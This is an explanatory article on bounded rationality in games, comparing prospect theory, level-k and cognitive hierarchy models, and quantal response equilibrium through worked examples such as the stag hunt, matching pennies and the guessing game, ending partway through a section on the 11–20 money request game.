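# Bounded rationality in games: prospect theory, cognitive hierarchy and noisy best response compared

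## Which part of perfect rationality does each model drop?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results also depend on what other people decide. The standard version assumes that people weigh risks consistently, predict each other correctly and always take the best action open to them. Real players often fall short of this, in ways regular enough for economists and psychologists to model. This subject is usually called bounded rationality.

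Three families of models are meant to explain why people depart from perfect rationality, and each changes a different part of it. Prospect theory changes how players judge risk. Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models limit how far players reason about one another. Noisy best response models let players make mistakes when they choose, with mistakes less likely the more they reduce the player's payoff. One small game is enough to show these differences.

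### A stag hunt

A game consists of some players, a list of actions for each, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. In the stag hunt, two hunters decide separately whether to go after a stag or a hare. Catching the stag takes both of them, while either can catch a hare alone. Each hunter's payoff looks like this:

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 5 | −1 |
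| Hare | 1 | 1 |

If a hunter expects the other to choose Stag with probability p, the expected payoff from Stag is 5p − (1 − p), or 6p − 1. Hare gives 1 for certain. The two are equal when p is 1/3, which is the belief threshold. Above it, Stag is the best response, meaning the action with the highest expected payoff given what the hunter expects the other to do. Below it, Hare is the best response.

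Averaging payoffs in this way is the simplest case of expected utility. Each outcome gets a number, its utility, and a gamble is worth the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* explains that anyone whose preferences among gambles satisfy a few axioms chooses as if maximizing such a sum. Utility need not be proportional to money. If a payoff of −1 has utility 0 and a payoff of 5 has utility 1, the threshold equals the utility of a payoff of 1. The threshold is 1/3 for a hunter who values money in proportion, and 1/2 for a cautious hunter who values a sure 1 halfway between the worst outcome and the best. Both hunters are perfectly rational, so reluctance to hunt stag is not in itself evidence against the standard theory.

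A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others. Both hunters choosing Stag is an equilibrium, since each then faces p = 1. Both choosing Hare is another, with p = 0. A third equilibrium uses mixed strategies, which are probability distributions over a player's actions. If each hunter chooses Stag with probability 1/3, neither has a reason to change, and each earns 1 on average, the same as from hunting hares.

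So the theory permits both good and bad outcomes and does not by itself provide a way to choose between them. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) attributes this to the requirement that beliefs match behavior, since expecting Hare and getting Hare is just as consistent as expecting Stag and getting Stag. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two ways to choose. An equilibrium is payoff dominant if it gives everyone more than the other equilibria do, which here means Stag. Risk dominance favors the action that does better when a player has no idea what the other will do. In a symmetric game with two actions, this is the action that is best against an opponent who picks each action half the time. Against such an opponent Stag earns 2 and Hare earns 1, so Stag is risk dominant too. The two criteria would conflict if a hare were worth 3, because Hare would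 then earn 3 against that opponent and become risk dominant, although the Stag equilibrium would still pay more.

*Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality* (Wang, Akyol and Vasconcelos, 2026) describes the same kind of game with a single number, the task difficulty θ. Stag yields 1 − θ with a partner and −θ without one, and Hare yields 0. Subtracting 1 from every payoff in the table above and then dividing by 6 gives this game with θ = 1/3, so the task difficulty is the same quantity as the belief threshold.

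### Three assumptions

Camerer and colleagues divide equilibrium into two assumptions, that players are rational given their beliefs and that those beliefs match what others actually do. Including prospect theory in the comparison requires splitting the first assumption, because "rational" covers both how a player values a gamble and whether the player then picks the most valuable option. The three resulting assumptions are that players value gambles by expected utility, hold correct beliefs about others, and always choose the option they value most.

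Suppose a hunter's partner chooses Stag 40% of the time. Stag is then worth 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1, or 1.4, on average, against 1 for Hare, yet the hunter chooses Hare. Perhaps a loss hurts this hunter twice as much as an equal gain pleases. Stag is then worth only 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 2, or 0.8, and Hare is the better choice for this hunter. Or perhaps the hunter thinks the partner chooses Stag only a quarter of the time, which makes Stag seem worth 0.5. Or the hunter may have the values and the odds right but choose Hare by mistake, which is easy to do when the difference is only 0.4. All three explanations fit the observed choice, which is much of the reason the models are hard to compare.

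Each assumption has failed in experiments. Under expected utility, if two gambles pay the same amount in some event, changing that shared payment should not change which gamble a person prefers. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, tested this on 156 money managers, using bets on how the Dow Jones index would move the next day. In the first problem, one option paid $25,000 whatever happened. The other paid $25,000 if the index moved by less than 30 points, nothing if it rose by 30 to 35, and $75,000 if it rose by more. The safe option attracted 68%. In the second problem, both options paid nothing if the index moved by less than 30 points, and the other payments stayed the same. This time 77% chose the option with the $75,000 prize. Just over half of the managers chose the safe option in the first problem and the $75,000 option in the second, a pattern that expected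 utility cannot explain at any level of risk aversion.

The classic evidence on beliefs comes from a guessing game. Players name numbers from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The only equilibrium is for everyone to say zero. Camerer and colleagues report that the average in experiments usually falls between 20 and 35, so a player who says zero will normally lose. But the average moves close to zero when the same group plays repeatedly, which suggests that players are more likely to learn correct beliefs through experience than to start with them.

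With only two players, the same game no longer requires predicting what the opponent will do. Two-thirds of the average of two numbers is always closer to the lower one, so zero wins or ties against any number, and no belief about the opponent can justify choosing another. Camerer and colleagues recommend assuming an average of 1.5 steps of reasoning. Their model then implies that about 78% of players should choose exactly zero, but they concede that far fewer do. Some players evidently miss the best action even when they don't need to predict anything to find it.

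Prospect theory drops expected-utility preferences, level-k and cognitive hierarchy models drop accurate beliefs, and quantal response equilibrium (QRE), the equilibrium version of noisy best response, drops exact best response. *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies* (Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, 2008) describes the last two families as opposites, because QRE keeps statistically accurate beliefs and relaxes best response, while cognitive hierarchy does the reverse.

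| Model | Value of risk | Beliefs about others | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | Expected utility | Correct | Exact |
| Prospect theory in a game | Gains and losses, with distorted probabilities | Correct | Exact |
| Level-k, cognitive hierarchy | Expected utility | Others reason less than oneself | Exact, except at level 0 |
| QRE | Expected utility | Correct, errors included | Noisy |

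In the cognitive hierarchy model, players above level 0 best respond to a belief about the levels below them. Level-0 players instead follow a simple rule, usually picking at random, because the reasoning needs a starting point.

Converting the original stag hunt to the version with θ means subtracting 1 from every payoff and dividing by 6, which affects some models but not others. A Nash player who values money in proportion to its amount behaves the same in both games, because the threshold stays at 1/3. So does a level-k player, whose choice depends only on which side of the threshold a belief falls. The subtraction doesn't affect a noisy player, but the division shrinks the advantage of one action over the other to a sixth. Mistakes therefore become more common unless the player's precision, the parameter that sets how sharply choice follows payoffs, rises sixfold. For a prospect-theory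 player who measures gains and losses from zero, the subtraction alone changes the problem, because the hare goes from a gain of 1 to nothing and a failed stag hunt goes from a loss of 1 to a loss of 2. Two games that a textbook would treat as identical can therefore produce different behavior, and how it differs depends on which assumption fails.

A model can also relax more than one assumption. *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (Evans and Prokopenko, 2021) uses one parameter for how exactly players choose and another for how consistent their beliefs are, and recovers Nash behavior when both take the values for perfect rationality. Rogers and colleagues prove that cognitive hierarchy is a limiting case of an extended QRE in which players differ in precision and underestimate the precision of others.

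### From Simon to the founding papers

Criticism of perfect rationality is older than any of these models. In 1953, the American social scientist Herbert Simon wrote *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, a RAND Corporation paper on choice by organisms with limited powers of computation. In the journal version, published in 1955, he criticized the concept of "economic man", who knows the alternatives, has stable preferences and can calculate which alternative is best. Simon saw no evidence that people perform such calculations in situations of any complexity, and he named game theory as an example of the "global rationality" that real people can only crudely approximate.

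One of Simon's illustrations was chess, where sixteen moves from a middle-game position allow roughly 10²⁴ legal continuations. Simon found that a player who looked only for moves leading to clearly won positions could get by with examining fewer than 100. The general rule, called satisficing, is to decide what would be good enough and stop searching once it is found. For example, someone who is selling a house and receives offers one at a time sets an acceptable price and takes the first offer that meets it. Simon introduced the term "bounded rationality" for the wider program in 1957.

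None of the three families is Simon's own model. In level-k thinking, a level-2 player still picks the best action against the opponent they imagine, and cuts short only the reasoning about what others think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a variant of satisficing, which stretches the term.

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 as an account of individual choices between gambles. Their 1992 revision, cumulative prospect theory, handles any number of outcomes and no longer ranks a gamble above one that is plainly better, as the original could. The limited-reasoning models grew out of experiments on games. Rogers and colleagues trace them back at least to Stahl and Wilson (1994), in *Experimental evidence on players' models of other players*. Rosemarie Nagel's guessing-game experiments followed in 1995, and Camerer, Ho and Chong's cognitive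 hierarchy model in 2004. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) brought noisy choice into equilibrium theory in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*. They took statistical models of individual choice and had every player both respond noisily and expect the others to do the same.

### Is prospect theory a model of bounded rationality?

In prospect theory, a player values options in an unusual way but always chooses the one with the highest value. Offered the same gamble under the same description a hundred times, the player makes the same choice every time, ties aside. "Imprecise choice" is therefore a poor description of prospect theory, though a fair one of quantal response equilibrium (QRE).

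Authors classify prospect theory differently. Wang and colleagues list it with level-k and QRE among the models of bounded rationality that followed Simon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers it as bounded rationality, on the grounds that Kahneman and Tversky incorporated what psychologists knew about how people decide. But the same entry warns that not every departure from expected utility is a candidate for modeling bounded rationality. Evans and Prokopenko sort models by whether they relax best response or consistent beliefs, and prospect theory fits neither category.

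The best argument for treating prospect theory as a theory of preferences comes from experiments with large stakes. If people overweight small probabilities because careful thought is not worth the effort, they should stop when enough money is at stake. Tversky and Kahneman cite a study by Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata in which students in Beijing could earn about three times their normal monthly income in one session. The students still valued a 5% chance of a prize at three times its expected value on average. Tversky and Kahneman accept that money can remove careless errors, but conclude that the effort of thinking does not explain the overweighting that remains. In models of noisy choice, by contrast, higher stakes should bring behavior closer to the best response.

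Framing effects, however, are hard to call preferences, because people often reverse a choice when the same outcomes are described as losses instead of gains. Tversky and Kahneman write that people use shortcuts to simplify complex problems before evaluating them, which is close to Simon's view. Prospect theory seems to combine a stable way of valuing gains and losses with a limited way of deciding which outcomes count as gains and which as losses.

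Probability weighting is harder to place. It could mean that people misjudge the odds, or that they know the odds but prefer to act as if the odds were different, an interpretation the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to the decision theorist Peter Wakker. The interpretation determines which column of the table the distortion belongs in, since a hunter who misjudges the chance of a partner choosing Stag has a false belief about the partner. According to the encyclopedia, the distortion also appears to vanish when people learn probabilities by sampling instead of reading them. Players in a repeated game learn about their opponents in a similar way, so weights measured on printed gambles may not carry over to games.

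Noisy choice has a similar ambiguity. Rogers and colleagues point out that one can read QRE as a model in which everyone best responds exactly, but to payoffs that include a private disturbance the researcher cannot see. On that reading, an apparent mistake reflects a temporary preference. Prospect theory and QRE still differ when a hunter faces the same decision again, because loss aversion pushes toward the hare every time, while a new disturbance may favor the stag next time.

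## How does noisy best response work?

In the stag hunt, Stag beats Hare by 0.4 on average against a partner who chooses Stag 40% of the time. A model of noisy choice has to turn that lead into a probability of choosing Stag, and the usual formula for this is the logit rule. When two actions have expected payoffs π₁ and π₂, the player takes the first with probability

P₁ = exp(λπ₁) / (exp(λπ₁) + exp(λπ₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(π₁ − π₂)))

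With more actions, the denominator has one term for each. λ is the player's precision. At λ = 0 every exponential equals 1, so the player chooses each action with equal probability. As λ goes to infinity, the probability of the better action goes to 1, which is exact best response. The hunter chooses Stag 60% of the time with λ = 1 and 88% of the time with λ = 5. If Stag led by 2 instead of 0.4, a hunter with λ = 1 would also choose it 88% of the time.

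The idea comes from psychology. People who compare two lights seldom err when one is much brighter, but do little better than guessing when the two are nearly equal (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005, *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*). In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a rule in which the chance of choosing an option is its strength divided by the total strength of all the options. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, point out that applying this rule directly to payoffs fails when payoffs are negative, and that adding the same amount to every payoff changes the rule's predictions. Using the exponential of each payoff instead solves both problems.

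### Two ways to derive the formula

The first derivation assumes that the player maximizes but sees each payoff with an error. Action j appears to be worth πⱼ + εⱼ/λ, where the εⱼ are independent draws from the same distribution. The player takes whichever action appears best. A higher λ makes the error εⱼ/λ smaller. The logit rule follows if the εⱼ have an extreme-value distribution, in which the probability of a draw below x is exp(−e^(−x)).

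To see why, write Δ for π₁ − π₂. The player takes action 1 when ε₂ is less than ε₁ + λΔ. If ε₁ equals x, this happens with probability exp(−e^(−x) · e^(−λΔ)). Averaging over all values of x, which have density e^(−x) · exp(−e^(−x)), gives

P₁ = ∫ e^(−x) · exp(−e^(−x) · (1 + e^(−λΔ))) dx

Substituting t = e^(−x) turns this into the integral of exp(−t(1 + e^(−λΔ))) over t from zero to infinity. The integral equals 1/(1 + e^(−λΔ)), which is the logit rule. Normally distributed errors give a similar S-shaped curve, called probit, which has no such simple formula.

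In the second derivation the player sees the payoffs correctly, but precise choice is costly. Evans and Prokopenko describe a player who starts from a default set of probabilities and pays for moving away from it. The player picks probabilities f to maximize

Σ f(a)·π(a) − (1/λ) · Σ f(a) · log(f(a)/d(a))

where d is the default. The first sum is the expected payoff. The second measures how far the choice has moved from the default, in units of information, and 1/λ is the price of each unit. Setting the derivative for each action to the same constant, so that the probabilities still add up to 1, makes f(a) proportional to d(a)·exp(λπ(a)). If the default is to pick every action equally often, this is the logit rule again.

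Suppose one of two actions is better by 30 cents and λ is 5 per dollar. Always taking the better action earns 15 cents more than tossing a coin, but the precision costs about 14 cents, leaving a net gain of about 1 cent. Taking it 82% of the time earns only 9.5 cents more than tossing a coin but costs about 4.4 cents, leaving about 5 cents. On this account, removing the remaining mistakes would take more effort than it is worth, which is close to Simon's idea of bounded rationality.

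Both derivations lead to the same formula, so one cannot tell from choice frequencies alone whether a player misjudges payoffs or saves effort. Assuming a different error distribution or a different measure of effort would give a curve other than the logit.

### Equilibrium with noisy players

In a game, the expected payoffs in the formula depend on what the other players do, and their choices are noisy too. Given any set of mixed strategies, one per player, we can compute each action's expected payoff against the other players' strategies, then apply the logit rule to get a new set. A quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is a fixed point of this procedure, meaning a set of mixed strategies that it leaves unchanged. In a QRE, each player responds noisily to the others' actual noisy play.

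McKelvey and Palfrey proved that at least one QRE always exists. Their proof uses Brouwer's theorem, by which any continuous map from a closed, bounded and convex set into itself has a fixed point. Mixed strategies form such a set, and logit responses vary continuously with them. With two identical players and two actions, a graph can show why a QRE exists. It plots the probability that one player takes the first action against the probability that the other does. The curve starts above 0 on the left and ends below 1 on the right, so it must cross the diagonal, where the two probabilities are equal and the players are at a QRE.

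A game may have more than one QRE. In a 2018 example from Goeree and colleagues, two people each choose high or low effort. High effort costs an extra 0.4 and brings an extra 1, but only if the partner also chooses it. If the partner does so with probability p, the expected payoff from high effort exceeds that from low effort by p − 0.4, and a symmetric QRE solves p = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(p − 0.4))). At λ = 1 the only solution is about 53%. At λ = 10 there are three, at about 2%, 33% and 99.7%. The middle one is unstable because players who believe p is slightly above it respond by choosing high effort with an even higher probability.

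Researchers usually deal with this by following the principal branch, the continuous path of solutions that starts from random play at λ = 0. In the effort game it passes through 53% at λ = 1, 87% at λ = 4 and 99.7% at λ = 10. The other two solutions appear only when λ reaches about 7, well away from this path. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that in almost every game the path leads to a single Nash equilibrium, so it also selects among equilibria. In two-player, two-action games with two strict equilibria, where any player who deviates alone loses, it selects the risk-dominant one. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2017), in *Predicting human behavior in unrepeated, simultaneous-move games*, credit this result to Turocy's *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence*.

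The effort game illustrates why. When λ is small, the partner chooses almost at random, so whichever action is better against a random partner gains probability first. At a cost of 0.4, that action is high effort. At a cost of 0.6, it would be low effort, and the branch would lead there, even though both players would still earn more if both chose high effort.

However, the definition of QRE does not make the principal branch the correct prediction. Players who have already settled near another solution have no reason to leave it. A game with only one Nash equilibrium can also have more than one QRE. In *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria*, Harris, McCallum and Harré found that the solutions can split and rejoin as the parameters change, even in such games as the prisoner's dilemma. Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore state that they use the principal branch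 when they fit QRE to data, and *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2026) does the same.

### Matching pennies with a larger prize

In matching pennies, one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, Goeree and Holt (2001) had people play three versions once each. The table below shows the payoffs in dollars, with the row player's first. Only X changes between versions.

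| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | X, 0.40 | 0.40, 0.80 |
| Bottom | 0.40, 0.80 | 0.80, 0.40 |

Let q be the probability that the row player chooses Top, and p the probability that the column player chooses Left. The row player's expected payoff from Top minus that from Bottom is Xp − 0.40. The column player's expected payoff from Left minus that from Right is 0.40 − 0.80q.

The only Nash equilibrium is in mixed strategies, and players mix only when they are indifferent. The column player is indifferent when q is 1/2, whatever X is, so raising X from 0.80 to 3.20 should leave the row player's choices unchanged. Instead, the column player should choose Left 12.5% of the time rather than 50%, because that now makes the row player indifferent. It is hard to believe that real row players wouldn't respond to the change, since a $3.20 prize in the top row will probably attract them.

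QRE replaces the two indifference conditions with two logit equations:

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(Xp − 0.40)))

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(0.40 − 0.80q)))

The solution has no formula, but a computer finds it quickly. For example, when X = 3.20 and λ = 5, a row player who expected Left half the time would see Top ahead by $1.20 and choose it 99.8% of the time. The column player would respond by choosing Left only 12% of the time, and Top would then no longer be ahead. Both equations hold at q = 0.82 and p = 0.22. At these values, Top leads by 30 cents, so the row player chooses it 82% of the time. Left trails by 25 cents, so the column player chooses it 22% of the time.

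| | Top, X = 3.20 | Left, X = 3.20 | Top, X = 0.44 | Left, X = 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 12.5% | 50% | 91% |
| QRE, λ = 2 | 83% | 37% | 42% | 53% |
| QRE, λ = 5 | 82% | 22% | 36% | 64% |
| Observed | 96% | 16% | 8% | 80% |

When X is 0.80, both theories predict 50% for each action, and Goeree and Holt observed 48% for Top and 48% for Left. In the other two versions, row players' choices shifted strongly with their own payoff, which QRE predicts and Nash equilibrium rules out. Economists call this the own-payoff effect. Nash equilibrium predicts the column players' choices much better, since these shifted in the predicted direction and by most of the predicted amount.

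QRE correctly predicts the direction of the effect for both players but greatly underestimates its size. With X = 3.20, the predicted share of Top rises from 50% at λ = 0 to a peak of about 85% near λ = 3, then declines toward 50%, so no value of λ produces the observed 96%. With X = 0.44, the predicted share never falls below about 35%, while the observed share was 8%. Giving the two roles different precisions would fit the data, but the row players would need to be about six times as precise as the column players in one version and twelve times in the other, which is hard to justify when the roles differ only in their payoffs.

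More plausibly, the row players did not foresee how far the column players would move. A row player who expects a 50–50 opponent expects Top to pay $1.20 more on average, and with almost any precision, nearly all such players then choose Top. QRE rules out this mistake by assuming correct beliefs, which is a lot to expect from people playing a game for the first time.

When players have more experience, the prediction error is in the opposite direction. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, reanalyzed experiments by the economist Jack Ochs, in which 16 people per game played 56 to 64 rounds against changing opponents. The row player's large payoff was 1, 4 or 9 times the ordinary one. Row players again chose Top more often when its payoff was higher, but the increase was smaller than logit QRE predicted. Goeree and colleagues attribute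 the gap to risk aversion, which makes a payoff of 9 worth less than nine times a payoff of 1. Adding risk aversion to QRE gave a good fit.

### Regular QRE

The own-payoff effect does not depend on the logit formula. In their 2005 paper, Goeree and colleagues define a regular QRE as a fixed point of any response functions that meet four conditions:

- Every action has a positive probability.
- Choice probabilities change continuously and smoothly with expected payoffs.
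- Raising an action's expected payoff, with the others fixed, raises its probability.
- An action with a higher expected payoff has a higher probability than one with a lower payoff.

Existence again follows from Brouwer's theorem. The third condition compares one action before and after its payoff changes, while the fourth compares two actions at the same moment.

For matching pennies, these conditions are enough to prove that raising X raises the probability of Top. Suppose X rose but the probability of Top did not. The column player, who likes Left more when Top is less likely, would choose Left at least as often as before. Since X is higher and Left is at least as likely, Top's expected payoff advantage over Bottom, Xp − 0.40, would be larger. The row player would then choose Top more often, which contradicts the assumption.

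Random errors do not guarantee the fourth condition. Goeree and colleagues give an example with three options worth 1, 2 and 3, where the error on the first varies far more than the errors on the other two. The worst option then looks best fairly often, while the middle one almost never does. This cannot happen when the errors are independent and drawn from a single distribution, as in the logit derivation.

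Because regularity requires actions with equal payoffs to have equal probabilities, listing an action twice changes the prediction. A hunter who is indifferent between Stag and Hare chooses each half the time. If Hare is split into two equally good hare fields, the hunter chooses Stag only a third of the time, although nothing important has changed. *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (2025) traces this objection to the economist Gérard Debreu in 1960 and responds by dropping the assumption that errors are independent and identically distributed. Someone who overrates one hare field will probably overrate the other too, and a model with correlated errors can reflect that. Choosing how to list the actions is therefore a modeling decision in any application of QRE.

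### Should larger stakes mean fewer mistakes?

In the logit rule, λ always multiplies a payoff difference, so doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ, as in the rescaled stag hunt. Switching from dollars to cents doesn't change the predictions if λ is converted too, from 5 for each dollar to 0.05 for each cent. But if the amounts people can actually win double, the model predicts fewer mistakes unless λ falls.

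Wright and Leyton-Brown explain why QRE's dependence on the scale of utilities troubles theorists. In expected utility theory, the numbers that represent a person's preferences have no natural unit. Multiplying them all by ten represents the same preferences but gives a different QRE. They reply that the model still makes sense if people do play differently when more is at stake. That behavior would be reasonable, and the costly-precision derivation implies it.

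There is only weak evidence for the prediction that higher payoffs make choices less variable. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber (2000), in *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games*, varied the size of payoffs in games like matching pennies and found little support for it. Goeree and colleagues' 2005 paper also cites experiments by Susan Laury and Charles Holt, in which raising payoffs from several dollars to several hundred did not reduce the variability of choices.

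One remedy is a rule based on the ratios of payoffs instead of their differences. If all payoffs are positive, the probability of each action can be made proportional to its expected payoff raised to the power λ. Doubling every payoff then leaves the probabilities unchanged. In their 2018 paper, Goeree and colleagues apply this rule to the centipede game, where two players take turns either to take the larger share of a growing pot or to pass. At the last decision in one version, taking earned $3.20 and passing earned $1.60, yet only 75% of the players who got that far took the money. A logit player with λ = 2 per dollar would do so 96% of the time. The power rule, with one value of λ fitted to all stages of two versions of the game, gives 69%. Noise may not fully explain why players passed, though, because passing also raised the other player's payoff from 80 cents to $6.40, and some players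 may have been generous.

But the power rule has the same drawback as Luce's original, since adding a dollar to every payoff changes the prediction. If a rule for two actions uses only their expected payoffs and ignores added constants, it can depend only on the difference between the payoffs. If it also ignores multiplication, a difference of one cent must have the same effect as a difference of a hundred dollars, so large mistakes are no rarer than small ones. A rule can avoid this trade-off only by using something besides the two expected payoffs. In the 2002 study, for example, Goeree and colleagues rescaled utility so that the worst outcome in the game was worth 0 and the best 1.

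### How would players know how noisy the others are?

QRE also requires each player to expect the right amount of error from everyone else. An experiment on price competition shows that these expectations can matter more than the errors themselves. Two sellers each chose a price between 60 and 160. The cheaper seller sold one unit, and the other had to match the lower price and sold only a fraction of a unit. Slightly undercutting a rival always raises a seller's profit, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to charge 60.

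The average price was just under 70 when the fraction was 0.2 and 121 when it was 0.8. At 0.8, a seller loses little by being the more expensive one, so pricing too high is a small mistake. When rivals sometimes charge high prices, each seller also has more reason to charge more, so one seller's noise pushes the other's price further up. Without this feedback, errors around the Nash price would not have raised prices that far. Goeree and colleagues reported in 2018 that logit QRE predicts averages of 78 and 128, using a λ from an earlier experiment on a different game.

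People have no obvious way of knowing one another's precision, but the usual reply to this objection is that they don't need to. The sellers in this experiment met a series of different rivals, and a seller who has seen enough prices can respond to how often each price occurs without knowing why rivals choose it. On this reading, QRE describes where play settles after people have learned what to expect, so its poor fit to the one-shot matching pennies games is less surprising.

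That reply is hard to reconcile with one explanation of the noise. *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (2023) describes an interpretation of QRE as a shortcut for modeling players who are still unsure which action is best because they have limited experience. If so, the experience that teaches players how others behave should also raise their own precision, and play should approach a Nash equilibrium. QRE would then apply only to players with enough experience to predict others accurately but not enough to choose accurately themselves. This combination is possible if the errors come from something practice does not remove, such as inattention or changing tastes.

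The standard version also gives every player the same precision, λ. *Homogeneity Bias* notes that researchers usually estimate one value for all their subjects, although people in a large group surely differ. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber found that letting precision vary between players significantly improved the fit. When precision varies, players can also misjudge each other's. In Stahl and Wilson's quantal level-k model, as Wright and Leyton-Brown describe it, level-2 players respond noisily to level-1 players and know that those players are noisy too, but may be wrong about how noisy they are.

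## How do level-k and cognitive hierarchy models work?

People playing a game for the first time have not seen what others do, so they can only predict it by reasoning. Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models assume that these players reason in steps and stop after a few. Both models start from level-0 players, who ignore their opponents and are usually assumed to choose at random. A level-1 player best responds to level-0 players. From level 2 upward, the models differ in what a player believes about opponents.

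In the level-k model, each player expects everyone else to be exactly one level lower. If s₀ is the level-0 strategy and BR stands for best response, the strategy at every higher level is

sₖ = BR(sₖ₋₁)

In the cognitive hierarchy (CH) model, a player takes all the lower levels into account. If a share f(k) of the population is at level k, a level-k player believes that the share at each lower level h is

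gₖ(h) = f(h) / (f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k−1))

and best responds to that mixture. Such a player has the lower levels in the right proportions but overlooks everyone who thinks as far or further. At higher levels there are fewer such people to overlook, so beliefs become more accurate.

The shares usually follow a Poisson distribution:

f(k) = e^(−τ) · τᵏ / k!

Here τ is the average number of steps and the only number researchers have to estimate. The ratio of f(k) to f(k−1) is τ/k, so each further step is harder to reach than the one before. *A cognitive hierarchy theory of one-shot games* derives the Poisson form from this idea, on the grounds that working memory increasingly limits further thinking. With τ = 1.5, about 22% of players are at level 0, 33% at level 1, 25% at level 2, 13% at level 3 and 7% at higher levels.

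### The guessing game

In a game where players guess a number from 0 to 100 and the target is two-thirds of the average guess, a level-1 player expects the others to guess at random. Random guesses average 50, so the level-1 player guesses 33.3. In the level-k model, a level-2 player expects everyone else to guess 33.3 and therefore guesses 22.2. A level-k player guesses 50 × (2/3)ᵏ, which falls toward the equilibrium of zero as k increases.

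In a hierarchy with τ = 1.5, a level-2 player knows that levels 0 and 1 occur in the ratio 1 to 1.5, and so believes that 40% of the others guess 50 on average and 60% guess 33.3. The player therefore expects an average of 40 and guesses two-thirds of that, 26.7. The table continues the calculation, ignoring the small effect of a player's own number on the average.

| Level | Level-k guess | CH guess, τ = 1.5 |
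|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 22.8 |
| Very high | 0 | 22.3 |

Guesses in the cognitive hierarchy model level off because very high-level players have nearly correct beliefs. The average guess across the population is about 33.5, and two-thirds of that is 22.3. In the level-k model, further reasoning can make a player do worse. A level-4 player who guesses 9.9 in this population would normally lose to a level-2 player who guesses 22.2.

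In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) ran the game with groups of 15 to 18 people in a large classroom. Each group played four rounds, each with a prize of 20 German marks (about $13). For 67 people the target was two-thirds of the average, for 48 it was half the average, and for 51 it was four-thirds.

When the target was two-thirds of the average, the average first-round guess was 36.7, and nobody chose zero. Nagel drew an interval around each predicted number, 30 to 37 for level 1 and 20 to 25 for level 2. Almost half of the guesses fell inside these intervals, and few fell between them. At most a tenth were at level 3 or above. The best guess was about 25, so the level-2 players were close to winning.

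The guesses also moved with the target, averaging 27.1 for one-half and 60.1 for four-thirds. People could reach some of the level-k guesses another way, by repeatedly ruling out pointless numbers. Two-thirds of the average can never exceed 66.7, so higher guesses are pointless. If everyone avoids them, guesses above 44.4 become pointless too, and so on. With a target of half the average, this elimination gives 50, 25 and 12.5, which are also the guesses of levels 0, 1 and 2. With four-thirds, it rules out nothing, yet the guesses still clustered around the level-k predictions. Nagel concluded that most people's reasoning starts from 50, not from 100.

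### What do people look at before they choose?

A guess of 33 is consistent with level-1 reasoning, but someone might also choose it because it is their lucky number. In *Cognition and Behavior in Normal-Form Games*, Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Broseta (2001) looked for evidence of the reasoning itself. Their subjects played a series of two-person games on a computer that hid the payoffs. Subjects could look up payoffs as often as they liked, but only one at a time, and the computer recorded every look-up.

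A level-1 player expects the opponent to choose at random, so they need to know only their own payoffs. A level-2 player also needs the opponent's payoffs to work out what a level-1 opponent would do. Someone who never looks at the opponent's payoffs therefore cannot be predicting the opponent's choice from the opponent's incentives. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that when subjects' payoff searches departed from the pattern equilibrium analysis suggests, this helped to predict when their choices would also depart from equilibrium. Look-ups don't show how a player used the information, but this finding is hard to reconcile with the view that non-equilibrium choices are only last-moment slips.

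In 2006, Costa-Gomes and Crawford used a two-person guessing game in which each player's target was the other's guess multiplied by a given number. The multipliers and permitted ranges changed from game to game. Suppose one player may guess from 100 to 500 and has a multiplier of 0.7, while the opponent may guess from 100 to 900 and has a multiplier of 0.5. A level-1 player takes the middle of the opponent's range, 500, and guesses 350. A level-2 player expects the opponent to reason the same way and guess half of 300, the middle of the player's own range. That gives 150, so the level-2 player guesses 105.

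The opponent's target cannot exceed 250, so a player using elimination might instead rule out anything higher, take the middle of what is left and guess 122.5. The equilibrium guess is 100. Over a series of such games, each way of thinking produces its own sequence of guesses, which is much harder to match by chance than a single guess of 33. The necessary look-ups also differ, since a level-1 player needs the opponent's range and their own multiplier, while a level-2 player needs their own range and both multipliers.

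### The 11–20 game

Arad and Rubinstein (2012), in *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, designed a game to make level-k reasoning as easy as possible. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20. Asking for 20 is the obvious choice for someone who ignores the opponent. The best response to 20 is 19, to 19 it is 18, and each further step of reasoning lowers the request by one.

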